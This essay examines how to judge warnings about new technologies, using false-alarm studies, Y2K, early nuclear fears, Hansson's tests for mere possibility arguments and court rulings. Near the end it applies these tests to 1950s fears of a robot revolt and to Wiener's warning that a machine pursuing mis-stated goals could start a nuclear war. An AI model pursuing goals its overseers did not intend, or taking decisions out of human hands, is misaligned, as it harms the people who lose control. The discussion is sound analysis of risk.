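Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. They included thalidomide, asbestos, DDT and radioactive waste storage, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*. Mazur chose old cases because a generation of research had since changed the verdict on many of them. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

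That makes 58 percent valid, far above the 9 percent in the invented example, but the two figures measure different things. Lawless collected alarms that had grown into national controversies, so his list leaves out the many that faded within a week. It also leaves out the technologies nobody worried about, and without them no one can calculate how often harmless technologies set off an alarm. Most of the harms on the list were also ordinary in scale, and a drug that injures some of its users is much more common than a technology that threatens a whole society.

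Mazur also found that warnings were more often true when they came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a citizens' group, and when they did not appear in the middle of other health scares. Heavily publicised warnings were valid about as often as the rest. This supports sceptics in ignoring headlines, but not in ignoring the research behind them. The most famous exception, which Mazur names, is Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, when the public had just been through other alarms.

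Steffen Foss Hansen and his colleagues asked more narrowly how often governments had acted on a danger that did not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the study in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner later set it out case by case for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. For a case to count as a *regulatory false positive*, regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research does not count as a measure. Later evidence must also give "high confidence", which they take to mean at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

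They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. They checked each case against the findings of international scientific panels. Where no such panel had reported, they used national bodies, and where neither had, they used research journals. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

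| Category | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence supports both the hazard and people's or nature's exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm and no regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic considered one harm and left out others | Nuclear power |
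| Risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk creates another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was not there | Saccharin |

About a third of the supposed false positives were real risks, a little over a third remained open, and fewer than one in twenty met the definition of a false positive. Two of the critics' books, for example, had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 federal assessment found that it had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known harm. The label "real risk" therefore means that some harm occurred, even if the original alarm got the scale wrong.

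The four confirmed cases include a feared crop failure and two concerns about food safety. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to ruin much of the harvest for a second year. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that doesn't seem to occur in people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sell irradiated canned bacon after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that such food was safe.

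Swine flu is the most instructive of the four because the warning came from leading experts with reasons for it. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics also suggested that one was due. President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The government vaccinated about 40 million people before suspending the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. British researchers had found some contrary evidence when they injected six volunteers with the virus and only four became ill, with minor symptoms. In the terms of the earlier example, swine flu was a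 harmless case with a plausible mechanism.

Planting corn and vaccinating a population have little to do with holding back a technology, since both involve doing more of something. Of the four, only the saccharin label and the bacon decision limited a product that people wanted to sell.

Under these definitions, the fear of robots would be an unregulated alarm, like the fear that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, because no government acted on it. That category leaves open whether the danger was real, since it also includes asbestos in hair dryers, and asbestos causes cancer. Since there was no restraint in the 1950s, the period cannot serve as an example of restraint that proved needless.

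### Cox's criticism

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, had already objected to the criteria behind that conclusion when the study first appeared. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he welcomed the attempt to count false positives but argued that the criteria label uncertain risks as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. He says the study sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or disputed statistical associations as proven causes. For dioxin, it treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger was real. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would also explain why the study found so few false positives.

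Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and say they published their reasoning so that anyone can repeat the exercise. This makes the criteria easier to check, but it does not answer the charge that the criteria are biased in one direction.

The undecided cases alone leave wide room for disagreement about how many alarms were false. Excluding the unregulated alarms, the narrow definitions and the trade-offs leaves 64 cases, of which 32 are undecided. If all 32 risks prove real, 4 of the 64 cases are false positives, or 6 percent. If all 32 prove harmless, and regulators had acted on each, 36 are false positives, or 56 percent. Many may never be settled, because it is hard to be confident that something does no harm. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its category of "probably not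 carcinogenic".

The way the 88 cases were selected could bias the results in either direction. Most came from four publications. One of these, Mazur's book, covered true warnings as well as false alarms, but every case was listed because somebody had called it a false positive. Such a list should contain many false positives, so finding only four is striking and rather damaging to the critics. But these publications deal mainly with well-known scares. They would probably have missed an obscure rule that burdened one industry for no reason, and nobody knows how many such rules there are. Because the cases are a sample of complaints about regulation, they can't show what share of all precautionary rules is mistaken.

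Hansen and Tickner's explanation of why false positives are rare raises another problem for their conclusion. Regulators face slow procedures, court challenges and pressure from industry, so they tend to act only when the evidence is strong. Regulators this reluctant will make few needless rules but miss more real dangers. Their low rate of false positives is a poor guide to how regulators would perform if they acted early on weak evidence, as a stronger precautionary policy would require. The criticism does not undermine the more modest conclusion that many supposed false alarms were not false, and that anyone who uses one as evidence should check it first.

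### Averted disasters

Y2K is a good example of a story worth checking. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that power grids and banks would fail and that aircraft would crash. But 1 January 2000 passed almost without incident, and many people now remember Y2K as a panic.

The Y2K bug was real, and programmers had been repairing it for over a decade by the time the press took it up. Governments spent billions, a United Nations centre tracked each country's progress, and Russia and the United States worked together to keep glitches in their early-warning systems from setting off a nuclear launch. These efforts were meant to prevent failures, so the quiet New Year that followed can't be evidence that the work was unnecessary.

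The absence of a disaster after repairs doesn't prove that the alarm was justified. The repairs might have prevented a catastrophe or only a few months of wrong invoices. We can find out by comparing repaired systems with similar ones that nobody touched. If the untouched systems mostly kept running, the alarm was exaggerated, even though the fault existed.

Counting averted disasters as false alarms can distort a record badly. Suppose that of ten alarms, six were baseless, two warned of disasters that people averted, and two came true. A compiler who made this mistake would report that 80 percent were false, when the correct figure is 60 percent.

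### Which past cases to count

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate how often warnings of a certain kind come true. Any new warning belongs to several classes, so a debater who is free to choose the class can more or less choose the result. No prediction that the world would end has come true, but 58 percent of the warnings in Mazur's controversies were valid. Among the 88 alleged false positives, 32 percent concerned a real risk, if one accepts the classification.

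Sceptics about AI tend to choose the last of these and fill it with technologies that don't belong there. The investor Sarah Guo has claimed that people once saw everything from trains to electricity as the end of the world, but there is little sign that they did. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and shaking of trains might drive passengers insane. They were wrong, but they weren't predicting extinction. New Yorkers in 1889 feared overhead electric wires after one killed a lineman in public view, and they wanted the companies to bury the cables. The most extreme fears about Y2K were of chaos and accidental missile launches. None of these cases shows that people have repeatedly predicted human extinction from a technology and been wrong.

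Atomic physics is a better candidate, because scientists themselves raised fears of extinction that came to nothing. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that was perhaps only waiting for a suitable detonator, and in the same year Rutherford joked about a wave of disintegration that would turn the whole globe into helium. In 1922 Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic weights lay behind much of this speculation, mentioned that all the water on earth might be detonated, but dismissed the possibility as too remote to take seriously. One field is a very small sample, though, and its record also includes a reason to be careful about taking reassurance from it.

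### The reassurance of 1940

In the spring of 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms could split, American newspapers asked whether the experiments might blow up two miles of landscape or even the entire earth. Badash and colleagues describe how physicists tried to calm these fears. Wendell Furry of Harvard said that a large enough mass of the right kind of uranium would tear a big hole in the landscape, but he thought this very unlikely to happen and called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash". Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on the subject, answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard first suggested keeping the research secret. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Fermi considered a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 percent.

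The following year, *Scientific American* also published an article on the subject, *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, by staff writer Jean Harrington (1940). It described an experiment in which Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had placed uranium in water and started a chain reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split further atoms, and the worry was that the process would grow until it exploded. Harrington wrote that the reaction instead "runs down and stops like an unwound clock". She reported the physicists' caution that this might be true only under the conditions of their experiment, and added that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

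The caution was justified. According to the notes in an annotated edition of Harrington, ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for the reaction to keep going. The reaction can continue with heavy water or very pure graphite, which slow neutrons down but absorb far fewer, or with uranium that has a higher share of the isotope that splits most easily. Fermi had a reactor running in Chicago by the end of 1942, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945.

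Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote a commentary on the article, also titled *Don't Worry*. He argues that solid evidence of safety under known conditions does not by itself carry over to new conditions. It would if nobody could change the conditions, or if the result could be extended smoothly to other cases, but neither was true for uranium. Engineers looked for the conditions under which the reaction would not run down.

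Someone listing false alarms in 1940 could have included the atomic explosion and cited an experiment and most experts in support. Five years later the explosion would have had to come off the list, though the destruction of the whole earth could have stayed. This example is as hand-picked as the coffee one, and it proves only that a confident dismissal can be wrong. It is useful because it shows how the mistake came about, so a critic can check other reassurances for the same mistake.

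### Survivors and their records

Before the discovery of fission, Rutherford gave a friend another reason not to worry about atomic disintegration. If the alarming kind were feasible, he said, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1939 the physicist Otto Frisch similarly reasoned that since deposits of uranium still lay in the ground, a chain reaction could not occur. Both men overlooked that engineers might arrange the material in ways not found in nature.

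Rutherford's version has a second weakness that Frisch's does not. Nobody would have been there to notice if the planet had exploded, whereas an exploding uranium deposit would have left a crater for geologists to find.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets where a new technology has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone within a century, and another 1,000 where the chance is 1 percent. After a century, about 500 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safer ones are still inhabited. Historians on all 1,490 find many alarms and no extinctions in their records. Philosophers have not settled whether this should make the historians more confident that they live on a safer planet. One could argue that it should, because 990 of the 1,490 surviving planets are safer ones, which raises the probability from 50 percent to about 66 percent. But the historians could not possibly have found anything else,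 so one could also argue that their finding should not change their estimate at all.

Even the more favourable answer gives little comfort about a recent technology, because the centuries before it existed did not test it. Disasters that leave survivors are a better guide, because people live to write about them and historians can compare the prophecies that came true with those that failed. Astral Codex Ten lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS among the cases where prophecies of mass death came true.

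## Telling a bare possibility from a worked-out danger

The record of past alarms helps in judging a new warning only if the new one resembles them, and a machine takeover resembles none of them. A critic therefore has to examine how the harm is supposed to come about, and whether the same reasoning would support the opposite conclusion equally well.

We can't skip this examination by simply stopping every technology that might possibly end civilisation, however thin the evidence. Some people argue for doing so, but in 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed why a rule like this can't guide anyone.

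### The catastrophe principle

Manson was studying the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that allow or require action against a grave threat before scientists have established it. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises his analysis, in which every version has three parts. The damage condition names the harm, the knowledge condition states how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy states what they should then do. If the harm is a catastrophe and the knowledge required is only that nobody can rule it out, Manson calls the result the *catastrophe principle*.

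Suppose a government had applied this principle to computers in 1950. For all anyone knew, the machines would one day seize control, so the principle would have required a ban. But for all anyone knew, a country without computers would misread its radar and start a nuclear war, so the principle would also have forbidden the ban. Someone can invent a similar story about any course of action, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids everything.

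Turner and Hartzell compare this objection to an old reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. His critics answered that God might punish those who believe out of caution and reward those who follow the evidence. If bare possibility is all that counts, there is as much reason for unbelief as for belief.

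Defenders of the catastrophe principle give it up if they make the natural reply that banning computers is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than building them. They may be right, but they are comparing likelihoods. *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* (2005) agrees with Manson on calls to halt research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes.

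The obvious fix is to require more knowledge before the rule applies. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version that applies only if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" for the activity to lead to a catastrophe. This condition excludes most of the invented stories. Turner and Hartzell warn against requiring too much evidence, because the rule would then no longer cover the uncertain cases people wanted it for. They also doubt that anyone can say exactly how much evidence is enough.

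### When a bare possibility is enough

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a less sweeping view than Manson's objection might suggest. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he uses the term *mere possibility argument* for any argument that draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will have certain consequences. Such an argument can favour a technology as well as oppose it. "Nanotechnology could lead to mind control, so we should not develop it" has the same form as "nanotechnology could clear blocked arteries, so we should develop it". Hansson observes that each side notices the uncertainty in the other's predictions and plays down the uncertainty in its own.

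Some of these arguments are good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, but the visitor should obviously listen. The same kind of argument is much less persuasive as a reason to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the organ that needs them. The devices might prove toxic after many years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

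The visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down, whereas patients may lose a great deal if the research stops. Another difference, which Hansson does not mention, is that we know how a loaded pistol kills and are unsure only whether this one is loaded. With most warnings about future technology, the mechanism itself is in doubt.

### Five steps for a mere possibility argument

Hansson later arranged his tests into a procedure of five steps.

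People tend to consider only the possibilities that somebody has already put to them, and to pick the ones that suit their existing view. Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) that the danger is greatest when wealthy or passionate groups have organised on one side of an issue and nobody has organised on the other. The public then gets the impression that every possibility supports the same side. The remedy is to write down the best possibility on each side before judging any of them.

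Scientific evaluation may turn a possibility into a probability. For example, about half of all smokers die early because they smoke, while the dangers of eggs and milk are quite uncertain, even if newspapers report that these foods can kill too.

Evaluating a possible danger may also show that it isn't real. In 1969 a warning circulated that polywater, a supposed new form of water, would convert ordinary water into more of itself until it had replaced all the water on earth and killed everything. Some people proposed precautions. But the properties claimed for polywater made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. Hansson adds that people can invent any number of such chemical doomsdays. If we took them all seriously, we would have to prohibit all chemical synthesis, and therefore every new medicine.

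Science can seldom prove that something will never happen, but it can check whether there is any reason to expect it. Hansson gives the example of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield claimed that the vaccine causes autism, in an article now known to rest on falsified data. Researchers compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people and found no difference in how common autism was, and no one has described a plausible mechanism. An unknown mechanism may still exist, but skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream may also cause autism in some unknown way, and it is equally possible that the vaccine protects against it. Hansson concludes that people can disregard the possibility that the vaccine causes autism in every practical decision.

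Scientists can get this step wrong, as they did with uranium in 1940. An evaluation matters most when it covers the conditions described in the warning. The vaccine studies did so because they covered the same vaccine and the same kind of people that the warning concerned.

The *test of alternative effects*, one of two symmetry tests, is to check whether the technology might just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Some critics of nanotechnology feared insect-sized flying robots that armies could use to attack. Hansson replies that armies could equally use them to gather intelligence, and that countries which know more about each other may be less likely to go to war. A critic could answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and a defender that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't settle this dispute. He values the test because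 it makes both sides state their assumptions, for instance that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive.

The *test of alternative causes* is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. But the world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine, and any useful new technology may add another, including whatever a government funds in place of nanotechnology. The warning is therefore no reason to single out nanotechnology. The hope that nanotechnology will make it cheap to remove salt from seawater fails the same test, because until someone outlines how it would do so, biotechnology might provide the answer just as well.

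A harm that is equally likely whether or not people develop a technology does not affect the decision to develop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would cost $1 trillion and that its chance in a given year is 3 in a million either way. The expected loss is $3 million in both cases, so it favours neither choice. If the technology raises the chance to 10 in a million by some specific route, the expected loss rises to $10 million, and only the extra $7 million counts against the technology.

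Hansson wants to use the symmetry tests where nobody has such numbers, so he lets an opposing possibility count when people cannot tell which is more plausible. In practice, whoever gives the warning must show that the two differ in plausibility. This is reasonable protection against invented catastrophes, although two dangers may look equally plausible only because nobody has studied either.

The test of alternative effects defeats a warning only if the opposite effect matters at least as much as the feared one. If the feared harm is human extinction, a cheaper way to make steel will not balance it. A defender of the technology would have to show that it might also prevent something comparable, such as a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Hansson notes that if the two effects balance exactly, the warning fails, but nobody has yet given a reason to go ahead.

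Hansson's criteria for judging how serious the remaining possibilities are include novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance. They make sense as a guide to how much people should worry about what they don't know. Past safety gives little reassurance about something new. If an effect has no limits in space or time, it leaves no untouched region from which to recover, and the harm never stops. In a balanced system such as an ecosystem or the climate, a small disturbance may have large effects that are hard to reverse. The drug-carrying devices are novel, but a toxic one would harm only the patients who received it, and doctors could stop using it.

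Polywater would have fully met all three criteria. Anyone who started by assessing its seriousness would have ranked it near the top of the world's problems, which is a good reason to evaluate the science first.

**Ask which choice people could defend afterwards.** This step takes more explaining, because hindsight makes it easy to judge badly.

### Defending a choice afterwards

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, asks decision-makers to imagine several possible futures and look back on their choice from each. They may use only the information they had when they chose, and they judge by the values they hold now. This excludes ordinary regret. Someone who declines to invest in a risky company may regret it when the shares soar and still know the decision was right at the time.

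In one of Hansson's examples, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a building he will use only temporarily. No fire breaks out before he leaves. He can still defend the purchase, because when he made it he had to allow for the possibility of a fire in which the alarm would save lives. If a fire does break out, he may wish he had bought a far more expensive sprinkler system. But he can still defend choosing the alarm, because a fire was unlikely and the cost of sprinklers would have ruled out other investments.

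The aim is to find an option that is morally acceptable from the viewpoint of every imagined future. If there is none, Hansson recommends judging each option from the future in which it looks most wrong, and choosing the option that looks least wrong by that test.

Hansson gives the factory owner no scores. Invented ones, running from 0 for fully defensible to 10 for indefensible, might look like this.

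| Option | Looking back after a fire | Looking back after no fire | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Alarm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sprinklers | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The owner should buy the alarm. Going without one scores 2 even if no fire breaks out, because he was careless and lucky. The sprinklers score 6 if, for example, he could have spent the money on guards for machines that regularly injure his workers.

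The rule differs from preparing for the worst possible event, which would favour the sprinklers, because each score already takes account of how likely a fire seemed at the time and how else the money could have been spent. It also differs from choosing the option with the best average result. Hansson points out that companies hardly ever defend a fatal accident by saying that their policy was beneficial on average. They admit that they should have done more, or they blame someone else. He takes this as a sign that people do not really accept the averaging rule once someone is harmed. An economist could answer that it only shows what companies dare to say in public.

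The method's weakness is that nobody can measure *f*. Two honest people may disagree about whether the sprinklers deserve a 6 or a 2, and at 1 the sprinklers would be the better choice. Using the method makes people say which future they would find hardest to face, though it does not remove such disagreements.

### Speculation in applied ethics

In his 2020 paper, Hansson asks when ethicists should discuss far-fetched cases. A philosopher testing a theory may use any example within the range of cases the theory is meant to cover. Duplicated and teleported minds are fair examples for a theory meant to hold for every conceivable thinking being, but irrelevant to one that covers only human beings as they are. Hansson asks philosophers to state which range they intend and preferably to justify it, since most take the wider one for granted.

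Hansson sets a stricter standard for applied ethics, which is used to advise doctors, engineers and lawmakers. There, an unrealistic scenario does harm when it draws attention away from urgent problems. His main example is brain implants. Ethicists have written a good deal about implants that could read or control a person's mind, but according to Hansson nobody has proposed a credible way to connect a machine to more than a tiny fraction of the brain's activity without destroying the brain. Personality changes, by contrast, are a well-known side effect of operations on brain tumours and aneurysms. They seem to be rare with the implants now in use, but because they already happen after other brain surgery, a surgeon who plans to stimulate a new part of the brain has good reason to worry about them.

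Hansson also argues that unfounded fears are hard to dispel once people have acted on them. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily postponed certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After intensive study, a conference in February 1975 agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the experiments resumed with safeguards. Hansson writes that decades of evidence have confirmed that decision, yet activists and some ethicists still describe genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects. In the early 1980s many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but in 2020 many countries still had one.

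The lesson of both cases is that a precaution should come with a way to end it, not that people should have ignored the original worry. Both began with a reasonable precaution, and the biologists in particular did much of what the five steps recommend: they took a possibility seriously, had experts examine it, and relaxed the limit when the danger proved manageable.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

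The philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes a more basic complaint in *If and Then* (2007), about statements that begin with a possible technology and end with a demand for attention now. An example is the claim that if machines could one day read thoughts, then we must protect mental privacy. The first half presents the technology as merely possible, but the second half treats it as bound to arrive. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

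Nordmann's most extreme example is a cure for ageing. If people could become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. Nordmann has no objection to that as a hypothetical question, but some advocates go on to imply that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, however remote its success may be.

Nordmann also shows how a little real progress can lead people to drop the "if". In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send 2 bits of information a minute to a computer. By 2006 they could send 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at "a similar rate of progress" the patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020.

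That phrase could mean growth by a fixed amount or by a fixed multiple. If the speed kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would reach about 173 bits a minute by 2020, or some 22 letters a minute. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would reach about 1.4 million. Speech at 150 words a minute needs roughly 6,000, assuming five letters a word and the same number of bits per letter. The first forecast falls far short of speech, and the second passes it before 2014. The data from 2002 and 2006 fit both, so the prediction depends almost entirely on which curve the forecaster prefers.

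Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is limited, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies that are changing the world now. He adds that nobody can soundly judge a future in which human beings themselves have changed, so he thinks ethicists should ask why people today should accept a given promise. He contrasts this with global warming. Publics and politicians first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and only then looked for ways to slow it.

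One argument Nordmann criticizes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, seemed at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as a step from "we can't be sure it is impossible" to "we must take it seriously", and compares it to the creationist demand that biologists offer absolute proof of evolution.

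This example now weakens Nordmann's case, since a machine passed Turing's test only 18 years after his paper. That does not make Bostrom's argument a good one, because a poorly supported prediction can still come true. But Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility, which takes much less support than asking a government to act on it. Nordmann's criticism is strongest when an "if" leads directly to a ban or a large public programme. It is weaker when a few philosophers think about a remote danger, which places little burden on anyone.

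Rebecca Roache argues in a 2008 reply to critics of speculative ethics, which Hansson quotes, that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them brings the greatest net benefit. Her example is the "extremely slim chance" that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the earth, a fear that had led to a lawsuit. Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, who edited a book on the ethics of nanotechnology, go further. They write that if a policy had even a bare possibility of leading to a war that killed millions, people would have a moral duty to consider that possibility seriously. They add that many ordinary things, from gas streetlights to aeroplanes, once seemed impossible or impractical, so it may be prudent to treat most such possibilities as reasonable until someone proves otherwise.

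Roache is right that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify an expense, just as a 2 percent chance of ruin can justify a safeguard in a bottle factory. But her argument applies only when we can estimate the chance, at least roughly, and we can't do that for a bare possibility. Hansson replies to her example that particles with at least as much energy as the collider's constantly strike the earth from space, so scientific evaluation could settle that fear. Lin and Allhoff's argument is weaker, because their list contains only inventions that succeeded, and a list of ideas that really were impossible would be much longer. Treating every possibility as reasonable until someone refutes it also raises Manson's objection again, because we would have to refute the possible catastrophes caused by restraint as well.

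People now have the same dispute about AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, critics accuse ethicists who study future AI of dwelling on hypothetical harms at the expense of current ones, as others had said of those who studied nanotechnology. This criticism is about how people should divide their attention, so it could be correct even if the hypothetical harms were real.

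### Where courts draw the line

Two European courts have had to decide what separates a hypothetical risk from one that counts in law.

The first case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission for this use. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would spread to people, and that doctors would lose useful medicines. The EU's own committee on animal nutrition had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the decision in court.

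In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance ruled that authorities may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical view of the risk, resting on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. They may act without conclusive proof if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk, even though its reality and extent remain uncertain. The court upheld the Council's ban on Pfizer's antibiotic feed additive because scientists could describe how resistance might pass from animals to people and had some evidence that it did.

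In the second case, a German citizen feared that the collider's experiments would create tiny black holes that would swallow the earth, and she wanted the German government to intervene at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint. It found that she had not coherently explained how the damage would occur, and that she had to engage with the scientific findings against her rather than rely on a general distrust of the laws of physics. The court also held that, however great the feared harm, she still had to show at least a conceivable connection between it and the experiments.

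With this last point, the German judges almost directly rejected the catastrophe principle, under which an enormous harm makes up for the lack of any argument. The Luxembourg ruling allows a regulator to act while experts still disagree. However, the two courts were answering different questions. The judges in the antibiotic case asked whether the law permitted a public authority's decision to act, while in the collider case a citizen wanted to compel a government to act. It makes sense to demand more from someone who wants to force a decision on an elected government than from a government defending its own decision.

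Both tests rely on the science of the time, so a true warning about a danger that no scientist can yet explain will fail in court. But so will many false warnings, and a judge has no way to tell which are true.

### Two warnings from the 1950s

The table applies Hansson's steps to the robot revolt of magazines and films and to Wiener's warning about misdirected goals, using only what people knew in about 1960.

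| Step | Robot revolt | Misdirected goals |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities pointing the other way | Robots might acquire a will and protect people | A machine might follow its instructions and serve its owner well |
| Scientific evaluation | No mechanism, and Samuel could trace his program's "intentions" to its rules | A working checkers program changed its own play, though experts disputed how far this would go |
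| Alternative effects | Fails: a kindly will is as plausible as a hostile one | Passes: a goal stated wrongly seldom improves on the one intended |
| Alternative causes | Passes: only machines could stage such a revolt | Passes only for machines too fast for people to correct |
| Seriousness | As high as possible | Low for a bottle factory, very high for a machine that decides on nuclear war |
| Defence in retrospect | Nobody could defend a ban based on films | People could defend keeping the launch decision in human hands |

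Each warning has a plausible opposite, so the first step does not distinguish them, but the second, scientific evaluation, does. An engineer could not evaluate the robot revolt because nobody had described how a calculating machine would come to want anything. If he doubted Wiener's warning, however, he could watch the weights change in the checkers program and then argue, as Samuel did, that people would always understand such machines well enough to control them. This disagreement was about a definite claim, and later machines could provide evidence on it.

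The symmetry tests further separate the robot takeover from Wiener's warning. If nobody knows how a machine would acquire a will, nobody can say what it would want, so a friendly robot is as likely as a murderous one. Wiener's mechanism is more likely to cause harm than benefit. An owner who programs a factory for maximum output when he wants maximum profit may get lucky, but most departures from what he wants will leave him worse off. People also pursue bad targets without machines, as when a manager with a production quota fills a warehouse with goods that nobody will buy. Machines add to this danger only because they may do the damage before anyone notices, so Wiener's warning applies to fast machines that control something important.

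Judged by seriousness alone, a robot takeover would rank far above the bottle factory, which helps to explain why robots got the magazine covers. Wiener's war machine ranks close to the robots. Learning machines were new, a nuclear war would have had effects without clear limits, and the balance between two nuclear powers was a complex system that a wrong move could upset.

The modest step Wiener asked for would look right in hindsight whether or not the machines proved reliable. Officers who kept the decision to launch could have defended their caution even if the machines had never failed, much as the factory owner can defend an alarm that never rang. If they had handed over the decision and the machine had started a war by following its rules, they could hardly have said that nobody had told them how it might happen.

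Wiener's comparison with the Greek slaves fails the scientific evaluation for the same reason as the films, because he did not explain where a machine's own purposes would come from. His narrower claim, that people can lose control of a particular decision to a machine that does as it was told, passes the evaluation.

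## Estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe

In 1960 nobody could have said how likely Wiener's war machine was to start a nuclear war by following its rules. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count. People can still estimate its chance by using physics to work out whether it could happen at all, or by checking whether the same conditions have already occurred in nature. They can also break the path to disaster into steps and estimate each one, or ask people with a good forecasting record.

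### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller worried that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat more air and spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, went to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on radiation. They decided that they needed more experiments, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945.

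Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a classified report in August 1946. They reasoned that the reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays when charged particles deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

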